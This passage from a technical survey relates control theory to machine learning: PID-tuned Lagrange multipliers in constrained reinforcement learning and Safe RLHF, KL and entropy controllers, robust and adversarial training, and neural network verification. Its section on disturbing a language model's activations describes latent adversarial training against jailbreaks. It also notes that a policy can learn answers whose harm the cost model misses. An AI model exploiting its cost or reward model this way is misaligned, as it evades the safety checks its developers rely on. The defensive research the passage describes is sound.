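which describes a weight on a spring with friction c. It oscillates whenever K is greater than c²/4. The price is still rising at every moment when the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit, and then drives the cost well below it. The price has to fall again before the agent can pursue reward properly, and by then it is too low. With K = 1 and c = 0.2, each swing over the limit is roughly half the size of the last. Stooke and colleagues saw the same pattern in real training curves, with λ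 a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

Adding a term p·x to the penalty makes it respond to the present violation as well as to past ones. The friction becomes c + p, and with p = 1.8 the oscillation disappears. The stability condition is the same as for cruise control, with m = 1 and q = K. A term for the rate of change of x acts like extra mass, slowing the cost as it approaches the limit.

With many weights, the damping is a matrix built from the curvatures of the reward and the cost. In 1988 Platt and Barr proved that the plain integral system converges to a solution that meets the constraint if this matrix is positive definite, meaning that it damps motion in every direction. Stooke and colleagues showed that the proportional term adds a matrix that never reduces the damping. This explains why the term should help, but it isn't a proof for neural networks, whose curvatures vary with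 the weights and can have the wrong sign. Existing convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning also assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, while the new terms are meant to make λ respond quickly.

### PID multipliers in Safety Gym

The resulting algorithm computes the price at each training iteration as

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂),

where Δ is the present violation J_C − d, I is the running sum of violations (never below zero) and ∂ is the latest increase in cost. Decreases count as zero in ∂, so the third term resists rising costs without resisting falling ones. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the ordinary Lagrangian method.

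Stooke and colleagues tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. A robot gets a reward for reaching goals in an open arena and a cost for touching hazards, which often lie in its path. The robots range from a single moving point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. The policy was a small network with layers of 512 units, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

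Under the ordinary method, the cost oscillated or overshot in most tasks. On one of the harder Doggo tasks, with a cost limit of 50 per episode, adding proportional control removed most of the oscillation for any K_I above 10⁻⁴, while rewards stayed fairly high for any K_I below 10⁻¹. An engineer could therefore misjudge K_I by a factor of several hundred and still get a usable result. Proportional control also lowered the total violation over training on all four tasks in this comparison, up to a K_I of about 10⁻¹.

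A very large K_I also stopped the oscillation without a proportional term, but it lowered rewards because the penalty swung between extremes from one iteration to the next and the agent spent much of its time learning only about the constraint. Proportional control kept the penalty steadier. In the example Stooke and colleagues show, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. They judged the reward achieved for a given amount of violation to be the best yet on the benchmark. The method also took little more code than the ordinary one, unlike rival methods based on Lyapunov functions.

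The right gains still depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the penalty coefficient must also be ten times higher, and the controller behaves as if its gains had shrunk tenfold. Stooke and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, which made the learning curves nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

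Feedback controllers are harder to use with several constraints at once. *LOCU* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested PID multipliers on a task with coupled constraints and found that they kept the constrained quantities close to their limits only in a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 10⁻³. Each multiplier changes the policy, which in turn changes every constrained quantity, so feedback loops that are stable on their own can disturb one another. An alignment developer might well want separate limits on deception, privacy violations and dangerous advice, and these would be coupled in the same way.

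### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, extended the Lagrangian method to language models. In ordinary RLHF, people judge which answer is better overall, but the most helpful answer to a question about committing a crime may also be the most harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model is meant to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative ones. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

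They first wrote the goal as maximum reward with a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they replaced it with a limit on the *average* cost. If g is the moving average of the cost minus the limit, the multiplier follows

log λ ← log λ + α·λ·g.

This is gradient ascent on the penalty λ·g with respect to log λ, which keeps λ positive. In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3, so an average cost of −2.5 would have raised λ by 2% in one step. As in Ziegler and colleagues' rule, errors accumulate in the logarithm, but here a larger λ also makes each step larger. There is no proportional or derivative term. The KL coefficient was fixed at 0.1 throughout.

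The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training. Over three rounds, the share of its answers to the evaluation prompts that human raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In head-to-head comparisons, human raters also scored the final model 364 Elo points higher on helpfulness and 238 higher on harmlessness, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three comparisons in four. These gains can't all be attributed to the controller, because each round also used new human judgements, and from the second round onwards researchers attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training prompts.

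A comparison with fixed penalties better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on reward minus ν times cost, with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the best two, 1 and 2, did worse than the adaptive multiplier λ in GPT-4's evaluation. This is fairly good evidence that feedback helps, and feedback clearly removes the need to search for a good ν. But a finer search might have closed much of the gap, because a fixed ν equal to the value where λ settles would strike the same balance between reward and cost.

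If the loop settles, it keeps the average cost on the training prompts at or below the limit. But if nine answers each have a cost of −5 and a tenth has a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3 even though the tenth answer is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead defines safety for each prompt-answer pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF does not give a probability that the trained model meets its average constraint. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains, the high-confidence method replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability.

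All these limits apply to the cost model's score. When classifying test answers as safe or harmful, Dai and colleagues' second- and third-round cost models were wrong about 15% of the time. A multiplier that relies on a faulty score can hold the wrong level of harm, just as cruise control holds the wrong speed when the speedometer reads 10% low. The language model also trains against the cost model, so it can learn to produce answers whose harm the cost model misses. After training, λ is fixed, so the controller can't respond if a new kind of prompt raises the cost.

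Multipliers can also cap a reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a version of Constrained PPO, a 2023 method. Training without a KL penalty first reveals the score at which further gains on the reward model start to make answers worse by a more trusted measure. A multiplier then holds the reward at that score, so the method depends on the trusted measure for its set point.

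### What training recipes use now

By 2026 most developers had stopped adjusting the KL coefficient by feedback. Fixed values were already common in 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, found that coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, while 0 and 2 worked poorly. According to Lambert, developers now use a small fixed coefficient or none. The recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty. Lambert and colleagues tried a small penalty when training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

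The main reason is that much of today's reinforcement learning takes its rewards from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Such a check is harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need to stay near the original model. Lambert adds that in long tasks with many tool calls, the more urgent problem is a mismatch between the model being trained and the slightly different copy that generates its data. Developers handle this by ignoring tokens on which the two disagree too much.

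Software libraries reflect the change. Hugging Face's popular TRL library has deleted its adaptive controller. For GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, the *TRL documentation* gives a default coefficient of zero and says that omitting the KL term is common practice. One of Hugging Face's published recipes, modelled on DeepSeek-R1, fixes the coefficient at 0.001. verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026, lists the KL penalty on rewards as off by default and its controller as "fixed", with "adaptive" as the alternative. AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module* also leaves adaptation off by default. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* and OpenDILab's *kl controller* still implement Ziegler and colleagues' rule, and OpenDILab's version still clips the error at 0.2.

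A few recent projects have gone the other way. *Pixelis* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons about images, and uses a PID rule to hold KL at 0.15 nats per token. The rule multiplies β at each step by

1 + 0.30·e + 0.05·I + 0.10·(e − e′),

where e is the error, e′ the previous error and I the accumulated error. Because the products build up, each term acts one level higher than its name suggests. The "proportional" term accumulates in log β, as in Ziegler and colleagues' rule, the "integral" term accumulates twice, and the "derivative" term adds up to 0.10·e, which is ordinary proportional control. This may be why *Pixelis* reports faster settling and less overshoot than with "proportional" updates alone, since the added term supplies the damping that an integral controller lacks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps an adaptive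 coefficient but drops the target KL, and adjusts the coefficient according to the sign of the training reward.

Feedback is also increasingly used to control entropy, which measures how varied a model's outputs are. If entropy falls too early, the model stops trying new solutions. *ReToolSQL* (2026) reports that entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in 40 steps in one run without a KL penalty. Its open-loop remedy used a coefficient of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. This worked, but the schedule had to be known in advance. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) found that a constant entropy bonus kept entropy stable early in a run but failed after step 200, and replaced it with a coefficient that accumulates corrections within fixed bounds. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proposes an adaptive controller, on the grounds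 that a fixed coefficient doesn't respond to changes in entropy during training.

The most complete use of control theory here is by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*. Learning from successful answers lowers entropy, and learning from failed ones raises it. Their controller therefore multiplies the weight of successes by 1 + α and that of failures by 1 − α, where

α = K_P·(H − H*) + K_I·(sum of past values of H − H*),

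H is the entropy and H* its target. Yang and colleagues prove that the proportional term is enough to reach the target if the training data always come from the current model. If the data come from an earlier version, as they often do in practice, proportional control alone leaves a permanent error, which the integral term removes, as it did for the car on the hill. They ran the method on models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the smaller one outscored two other leading models of its size on mathematics tests. Those models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the controller's effect. The theorem concerns the variety of a model's answers, not their safety.

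PID multipliers are still used for simulated agents. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) feeds a corrected cost estimate into one, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions newer controllers of the same kind. For language models with a safety constraint, the plain integral update is still standard. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this update with an upper bound on λ, on the same kind of data as Safe RLHF. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes plain gradient steps as usual practice and proposes "optimistic" ones instead. An optimistic step, in its common form, adds K·(2g − g′) to λ, where g is the present violation and g′ the previous one. Over a run, these steps sum to K times the accumulated violation plus K times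 the present one, which is proportional-integral control with equal gains.

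## Training against a worst-case disturbance

A Lagrange multiplier responds to harm only after the cost model has measured it. In robust control, the engineer prepares in advance by specifying a set of possible conditions, such as every mass between two values or every slope up to some gradient, and looking for one controller that can handle all of them. *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis*, a 2018 paper, warns that this can reduce performance, because a controller built for the worst member of the set is rarely the best one for a typical member.

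### A game between controller and disturbance

Robust control can be set up as a game. The controller chooses the input u to keep an error z small, and an opponent chooses the disturbance w to make it large. The opponent could win simply by pushing harder and harder, so the designer charges it for the size of its disturbance:

min over u, max over w, of ∫ (|z|² − γ²|w|²) dt.

If the system starts at rest and the value of this game is zero, no disturbance can produce an error whose size is more than γ times that of the disturbance, where a signal's size is the square root of its integrated square. If γ is too small, no controller can achieve this.

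For a given controller, the smallest γ that works is the *H-infinity norm* of the closed loop, the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance. In a linear system the worst disturbance is a steady oscillation, so the norm is the peak of the frequency response:

‖T‖∞ = max over ω of |T(iω)|,

where T(iω) is the ratio of error to disturbance at frequency ω. For the car with proportional and integral control,

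T(iω) = iω/(q − mω² + i(p + c)ω).

On a constant slope, ω is zero and so is T, because the integral term removes the error. T peaks at 1/(p + c) on rolling hills that rise and fall at the frequency ω = √(q/m). Changing q changes which hills are worst for the car but not the height of the peak, which only a larger p can reduce.

The same number also covers errors in the model. If the real car differs from the equation, the difference acts like an extra force that depends on the car's own motion. Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* starts from the small-gain theorem. This theorem guarantees stability if the unmodelled part is itself stable and its gain from speed error to extra force is below 1/‖T‖∞, which is p + c here. The engineer needs only a bound on the size of the unmodelled part, not a description of it.

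### Doyle's counterexample

Engineers had a strong reason to want such a bound. The standard optimal controller of the 1970s was the LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) design, which assumes linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. It uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements, then multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain. When the controller can measure every state variable exactly, the continuous-time optimal design provably remains stable for any actuator strength from half the modelled value upwards. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose abstract reads "There are none," showed that this guarantee is lost when the controller relies on the filter's estimate instead.

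The counterexample has two state variables, only one of which the controller measures. Let the real actuator be g times as strong as the model assumes. Stability requires

1 + (1 − g)·k·h > 0, with k = 2 + √(4 + a) and h = 2 + √(4 + b),

where a is the weight on errors and b the strength of the random forces that the designer assumes. Both k and h exceed 4, so an actuator 6.25% too strong always destabilises the system. With a = b = 1,000, an excess of 0.09% is enough. Asking for tighter control makes the controller more fragile.

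Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, checked whether a learned controller has the same weakness. They used gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points to search for a controller with four adjustable parameters on a discrete-time version of the example. The best one came within 8.3% of the optimal cost, but a 1.1% increase in actuator strength would have made it unstable. Training with more random force reduces the margins in this example, because such noise enters from outside the loop while a modelling error acts inside it. Randomly varying the actuator's strength by up to 40% during training did help, though it raised the cost.

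Fragile problems can also take far more data to learn. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis et al., 2026) studies a relative of Doyle's system in which one parameter, σ, sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. As σ shrinks, the cost of the best controller approaches a constant. But when the number of recorded trajectories, N, is large enough for the paper's bound to apply, the excess cost of a learned controller is at least proportional to 1/(N·σ^1.5), whatever the algorithm. If σ is 100 times smaller, keeping this bound the same therefore takes 1,000 times as much data.

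These results don't show that optimised policies are fragile in general. Lee and colleagues call their own example contrived. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows that any particular LQG controller tolerates some calculable mismatch, so Doyle ruled out only a single margin that holds for all of them. The lesson for learned policies is that a high score on the training objective is no evidence of tolerance to change. The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht argues that if a robustness problem appears in simple linear cases, nobody should just hope that it is absent from hard nonlinear ones. That warning seems right, but it gives no way to calculate a language model's margin, and it isn't obvious what would correspond to actuator strength.

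### Adversaries for simulated robots

Reinforcement learning usually maximises expected performance, while robust control focuses on the worst case. *The driver and the engineer*, by Bernat, Chen and colleagues, compares them to two different jobs in a racing team. Morimoto and Doya combined the two approaches in a 2000 conference paper, which became a journal article in 2005. They trained an "actor" to control a pendulum and a "disturber" to upset it, while a "critic" learned the value of the H-infinity game. Near the upright position, where the pendulum is almost linear, the learned solution nearly matched the analytical solution from H-infinity theory.

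They then trained controllers on a nonlinear task, swinging the pendulum up from below, with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. With a weight of 3 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded, but an ordinary reinforcement learner failed. The ordinary learner needed fewer swings under the original conditions. The exact match with theory was for a system with two state variables, and they did not check for one on the nonlinear task.

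*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to neural networks and to simulated robots with between 4 and 17 state variables. The adversary pushes on chosen points, such as a walking robot's feet, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. The two networks take turns learning, each while the other's weights are fixed. Even when tested without an adversary, the best policy for the two-legged walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the same learning algorithm trained without one. On the hopping and swimming robots, the best scores were slightly lower than the baseline's. The gains were clearer when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the ground's friction after training.

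Pinto and colleagues draw explicitly on control theory. They name H-infinity control in their abstract and cite a book that treats it as a dynamic game, a robust control textbook that Doyle co-wrote, and work by Morimoto and Doya. Their theory of the two-player game comes from outside control theory, mainly from Littman's 1994 work on Markov games, and they compare their adversary to the search for hard training examples in computer vision.

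The worst-case guarantee did not transfer. Solving the game exactly at each step would have taken too much computation, so the robot learns to resist only the adversaries it meets, up to a force limit that the designer picks. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that the adversary can also learn faster than the robot, push too hard and destabilise training. To address this, it optimises the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance, which brings the objective closer to the quantity that the H-infinity norm bounds. *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (2024) instead uses reachability analysis to set a physical bound on the disturbances.

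### The same formula without control theory

Image classifiers had a robustness problem of their own. A change too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training on

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y),

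where x is an image, y its label, θ the weights, L the loss and S the set of allowed changes. This looks like the game between controller and disturbance, but there is no feedback and nothing evolves over time. The network makes one decision about one disturbed image.

Mądry and colleagues credit the formula to robust optimisation and, before that, to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose earliest cited paper dates from 1939. None of their 29 references is a work of control theory, and the formula's resemblance to control theory does not come from borrowing. The fields do share some people. Laurent El Ghaoui co-wrote both the robust optimisation textbook that Mądry and colleagues cite and a paper on robust control of Markov decision processes that Pinto and colleagues cite.

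"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used projected gradient descent to find a damaging perturbation δ. This method repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping δ within the allowed set S. The results were a large advance for 2017. On handwritten digits, with each pixel free to move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the trained network still classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack tested. An ordinarily trained network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a much weaker attack. On small colour photographs, the method reached only 45.8% under attack, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training.

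These accuracies are upper limits, not guarantees, because a search by gradient steps finds a bad δ but not necessarily the worst one. Against a perfect attacker, the network's accuracy on digits would be at most 89.3%. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for some images and found that the losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that gradient methods will not do much better. They acknowledge that this does not exclude isolated, far worse points. The theorem that would justify their training step also assumes a smooth network and exact worst cases, and they had neither.

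### Disturbing a language model's activations

Tokens are discrete, so text can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can. Researchers therefore perturb vectors inside the model, either the embeddings that represent the input tokens or the activations in later layers, which is called latent adversarial training. According to *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), later layers represent concepts more abstractly, so resistance learned there may last better than resistance to particular inputs.

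*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a complete recipe. Each training example has a prompt x, a harmless answer y and a harmful answer y′. If f(x) stands for the activations and ℓ for the loss on an answer, which is low when the model is likely to give it, the objective is

min over θ, max over |δ| < 6, of ℓ(y; f(x) + δ) − ℓ(y′; f(x) + δ).

The adversary searches for a perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer likely and the harmless one unlikely, and training then adjusts the weights to undo its effect. The perturbations enter at the embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24. The search for δ takes 16 gradient steps, and the training run takes 500. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) applies both versions to Llama 2 7B, with the latent perturbation at the fourth layer, so the method can run on models with billions of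 weights.

If layers are treated as time steps, δ is a disturbance to the state, which is a familiar set-up in control theory. But *Efficient Safety Alignment* traces the method to adversarial training of image classifiers, not to H-infinity control, so any success the method has is weak evidence that control theory has transferred.

Recent work has tried to reduce the amount of training data the method needs. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier versions used 150,000 to 200,000 benign examples and 500 to 4,500 harmful ones to train models to refuse harmful requests. It replaces these examples with 66 statements about personality traits. The adversary pushes the model towards answers that don't fit the desired character, and the model is trained to give fitting answers anyway. Because the training data never mention harmful requests, any such request tests whether the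 resistance generalises. This is a sensible approach when developers don't know what attackers will do, but it depends on the desired personality traits also making the model harmless.

### Preferences that shift

A different group of methods perturbs the training data as a whole. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average loss over recorded comparisons, which makes sense if future users resemble the people who made those comparisons. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) argues that they may not, because preferences differ between regions and demographic groups and change over time. Its version of DPO minimises the highest average loss over all data distributions within a given distance of the recorded one.

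*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) measures the distance between two distributions by total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Suppose 90% of prompts are easy, with a loss of 0.3, and 10% are hard, with a loss of 1.2. The average loss is 0.39. An adversary that may move 10% of the probability makes the split 80 to 20, which raises the average to 0.48. Training against this adversary gives the hard prompts twice as much weight. The paper proves that its algorithm converges for log-linear policies, which are far simpler than a transformer with all its weights trainable.

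The choice of distance determines what the adversary can do. Xu and colleagues offer two versions. One uses KL divergence, which in its usual form is infinite for any distribution that includes something the original lacked, so the adversary can only reweight comparisons already in the data. The other uses Wasserstein distance, which also lets the adversary alter the comparisons, with larger changes adding more to the distance. This version requires choosing a way to measure how far apart two pieces of text are.

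Xu and colleagues report that both versions improved alignment on benchmarks when preferences shifted. *TPO* (October 2026) combined shifts in user groups, prompts and preferences in a single set. Its results were better than or competitive with those of standard DPO and earlier robust versions, which suggests that the extra structure does not always help. These methods again come mostly from robust optimisation. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025), for instance, cites work on KL-constrained optimisation and a robust analysis of global-warming policy.

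### The set that nobody can write down

An H-infinity bound holds for every disturbance because the calculation behind it covers them all. Adversarial training instead searches for harmful disturbances, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. This is especially a problem for a deployed language model, because the training adversary in the recipe above gets 16 gradient steps per example, while real attackers can study the finished model for months and share what they find. Proved bounds on a network's response to perturbation would provide the missing guarantee, but nobody can currently compute useful ones for models that large.

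Even with a perfect search for the worst case, someone must still choose the set of disturbances to search. For the car, physical limits determine the set, since roads have a maximum gradient and cars have a maximum load. But Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2026), in *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, complain that robust design often relies on perturbations that engineers specify by hand. Those engineers can at least measure the system and revise their figures.

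For language, the disturbances that matter include rewording, translation, fictional framing and slow build-up over a long conversation. No known distance measure puts all of these close to the original request while keeping different requests far away. The number of changed tokens doesn't work, for example, because inserting "not" reverses the meaning with one word, and a translation can change every token without changing the meaning. A ball of radius 6 around the activations contains vectors that no text would produce, and it may leave out the ones that an unusual prompt does produce.

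Developers can't keep enlarging the set of disturbances without eventually making the model useless. Mądry and colleagues note that if every pixel may change by more than half its range, an adversary can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier can then succeed. Similarly, a language model that resisted every large change to its activations would also ignore legitimate changes in what the user asked for. Developers therefore have to pick a set small enough to leave the model useful, and attackers can work outside it. *YOU CANNOT BAN MATH, SOFTWARE, OR PHYSICS*, by guillermopower, quotes the AI developer Anthropic as suspecting, in June 2026, that no provider could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its safeguards.

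## Proving bounds on a network's outputs

A *verifier* can prove that a network is robust, which testing with adversarial attacks cannot do. It takes a set of inputs, usually a box that gives each input variable a range, and calculates limits that the output cannot cross for any input in the set. Control engineers need the same calculation when a neural network controls a drone or a car, and the two fields now share many methods.

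### Intervals, straight lines and splits

Many networks use the function relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A very small example is

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

At least one of the two terms is always zero, so f(x) is just |x|, and its true range is 0 to 1.

The simplest method, *interval propagation*, computes a range for each operation in turn. For relu(x) + relu(−x), if x lies between −1 and 1, then so does −x, so each relu lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are *sound*, meaning that they contain the true range, but the upper bound is twice the true maximum. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, which the method doesn't rule out because it treats the two terms as unrelated.

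Splitting the range of x at zero removes the error. If x is between 0 and 1, the second term is always 0, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. In the other half, the first term is always 0 and the sum has the same bounds, so the combined bound is exact.

In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods in this family "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice. In theory, one could replace a network with a similar one on which intervals give tight answers, but the textbook says the construction probably grows exponentially with the size of the input domain.

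*Linear relaxation* keeps more information by bounding each relu between two straight lines. If z can range from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, relu(z) is never below the line αz, for any α between 0 and 1, and never above u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). In the example, ℓ is −1 and u is 1, so

relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When we add these, x cancels and the upper limit is 1, which is exact without any splitting. The lower limit depends on the slopes. Using the same α for both terms gives αx − αx = 0, which is also exact, but using 1 for the first term and 0 for the second gives x, which can be as low as −1. A good verifier therefore searches for the slopes that give the highest lower limit.

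Straight-line bounds do not always give the exact minimum. The function relu(x) + relu(−x) − relu(x + 0.5) has a minimum of −0.5 on the same range, but the best choice of slopes proves only that the function never falls below −0.75. Splitting the range at zero again gives the exact answer. On the right half, all three terms are straight lines, and on the left half, the line above relu(x + 0.5) fits more closely because the range is narrower.

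### How alpha-beta-CROWN works

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps. The α stands for the adjustable slopes and the β for multipliers that account for splits. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how it proves that F(x) > 0 throughout a box. It works backwards from the output and replaces each relu with a line, using the lower line where the relu raises the output and the upper line where it lowers the output. The result is a linear function of the input, a·x + b, that is never above F. Its minimum over the box is at a corner, so it is easy to compute. If that minimum is positive, F is positive throughout the box.

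One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient by backpropagation. But the lines depend on the range of each neuron's input, so the verifier must bound those ranges first. It gets the tightest bounds by running the same procedure on the earlier part of the network.

If the minimum is not positive, the verifier cuts the box in two and tries each half. It drops the pieces it has proved and keeps cutting the others, a procedure called *branch and bound*. It can cut the longest side, but Li and colleagues usually cut the side with the largest |a(i)| times its length, since that input contributes most to the uncertainty. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier also searches for counterexamples with the gradient attack used in adversarial training, because a single counterexample disproves the property. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample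 in the time allowed, it returns "unknown".

The computation required can grow very quickly. Halving every side of a box once makes 32 pieces if there are five inputs and 4,096 if there are 12. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 inputs, the number of pieces would have 925 digits. With that many inputs, a verifier can split neurons instead, treating "this relu is on" and "this relu is off" as separate cases, but k undecided neurons can still produce 2ᵏ cases. Good bounds eliminate most of them early. In the worst case, though, no known method avoids exponential growth, because the problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

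This method did not come from control theory, and the transfer has mostly gone the other way, from machine learning to control. Li and colleagues say it was developed in machine learning and present it to control engineers, who can use it to check stability conditions based on Lyapunov functions, among other things.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 16 main benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks the following year in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved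 3,108. Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

| Task | Type of network | Weights | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid aircraft collisions | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generating images of a car ahead | Convolutional, some with transformer parts | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying large photographs | Convolutional | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
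| Classifying small photographs (200 classes) | Convolutional | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Classifying small photographs (10 classes) | Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of weights is evidently not the main obstacle. The verifier solved every problem for a network with 138 million weights but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The comparison is imperfect because some of the large network's problems change only one pixel, while the transformer benchmark excludes easy cases. However, the transformers are also simplified, with only two or three layers and about 60% accuracy, and their problems allow each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range.

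Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies uncertain quantities, such as a query and a key. If x and y can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on their product still allow any value from −1 to 1 when x and y are both 0, although the actual product there is 0.

Training for provable robustness also lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained with recent methods that make verification easier. One of these networks, tested on photographs in 10 classes, classified 57.2% of unaltered images correctly and was provably right on 35.5% when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range. Mądry and colleagues' network scored higher on both measures (87.3% and 45.8%), but its robustness figure was not proven.

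Bugs in a verifier's code can also make its proofs wrong. The organisers penalised one tool, NeuralSAT, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN for one such answer. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner did. The designers had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so this benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

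### Networks inside a control loop

A neural controller's output affects its next input, so engineers need to bound the system's behavior over many steps, not just a single output. They do this by computing *forward reachable sets*. They start with a box of possible states, find a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and use that set as the starting point for the next step. Each step adds some error, which carries into later steps as if it were real uncertainty. Over many steps, the computed set can grow enormously even if every actual trajectory is well behaved.

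A separate annual event covers these systems. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on 12 benchmarks, including an adaptive version of the cruise control problem. Its state is the position, speed and acceleration of two cars, and the controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. The car in front suddenly brakes, and the tools must show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds. All four succeeded, the slowest in 3.2 seconds.

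The quadrotor benchmark is harder. The aircraft has 12 state variables, six of which start anywhere within 0.4 of zero, and a network with three layers of 64 neurons must bring it to a set height and hold it there. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control loops, had to split the starting region into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. CORA, originally a tool for reachability analysis of physical systems, took 33 seconds. It represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, curved shapes that encode uncertainties shared by several variables. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only when each of the six starting ranges was 100 times narrower, which made the starting region a trillion times smaller.

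CORA placed only sixth in the competition for networks on their own, though it did not enter every benchmark. Methods from control theory therefore seem most competitive when the physical system matters as much as the network.

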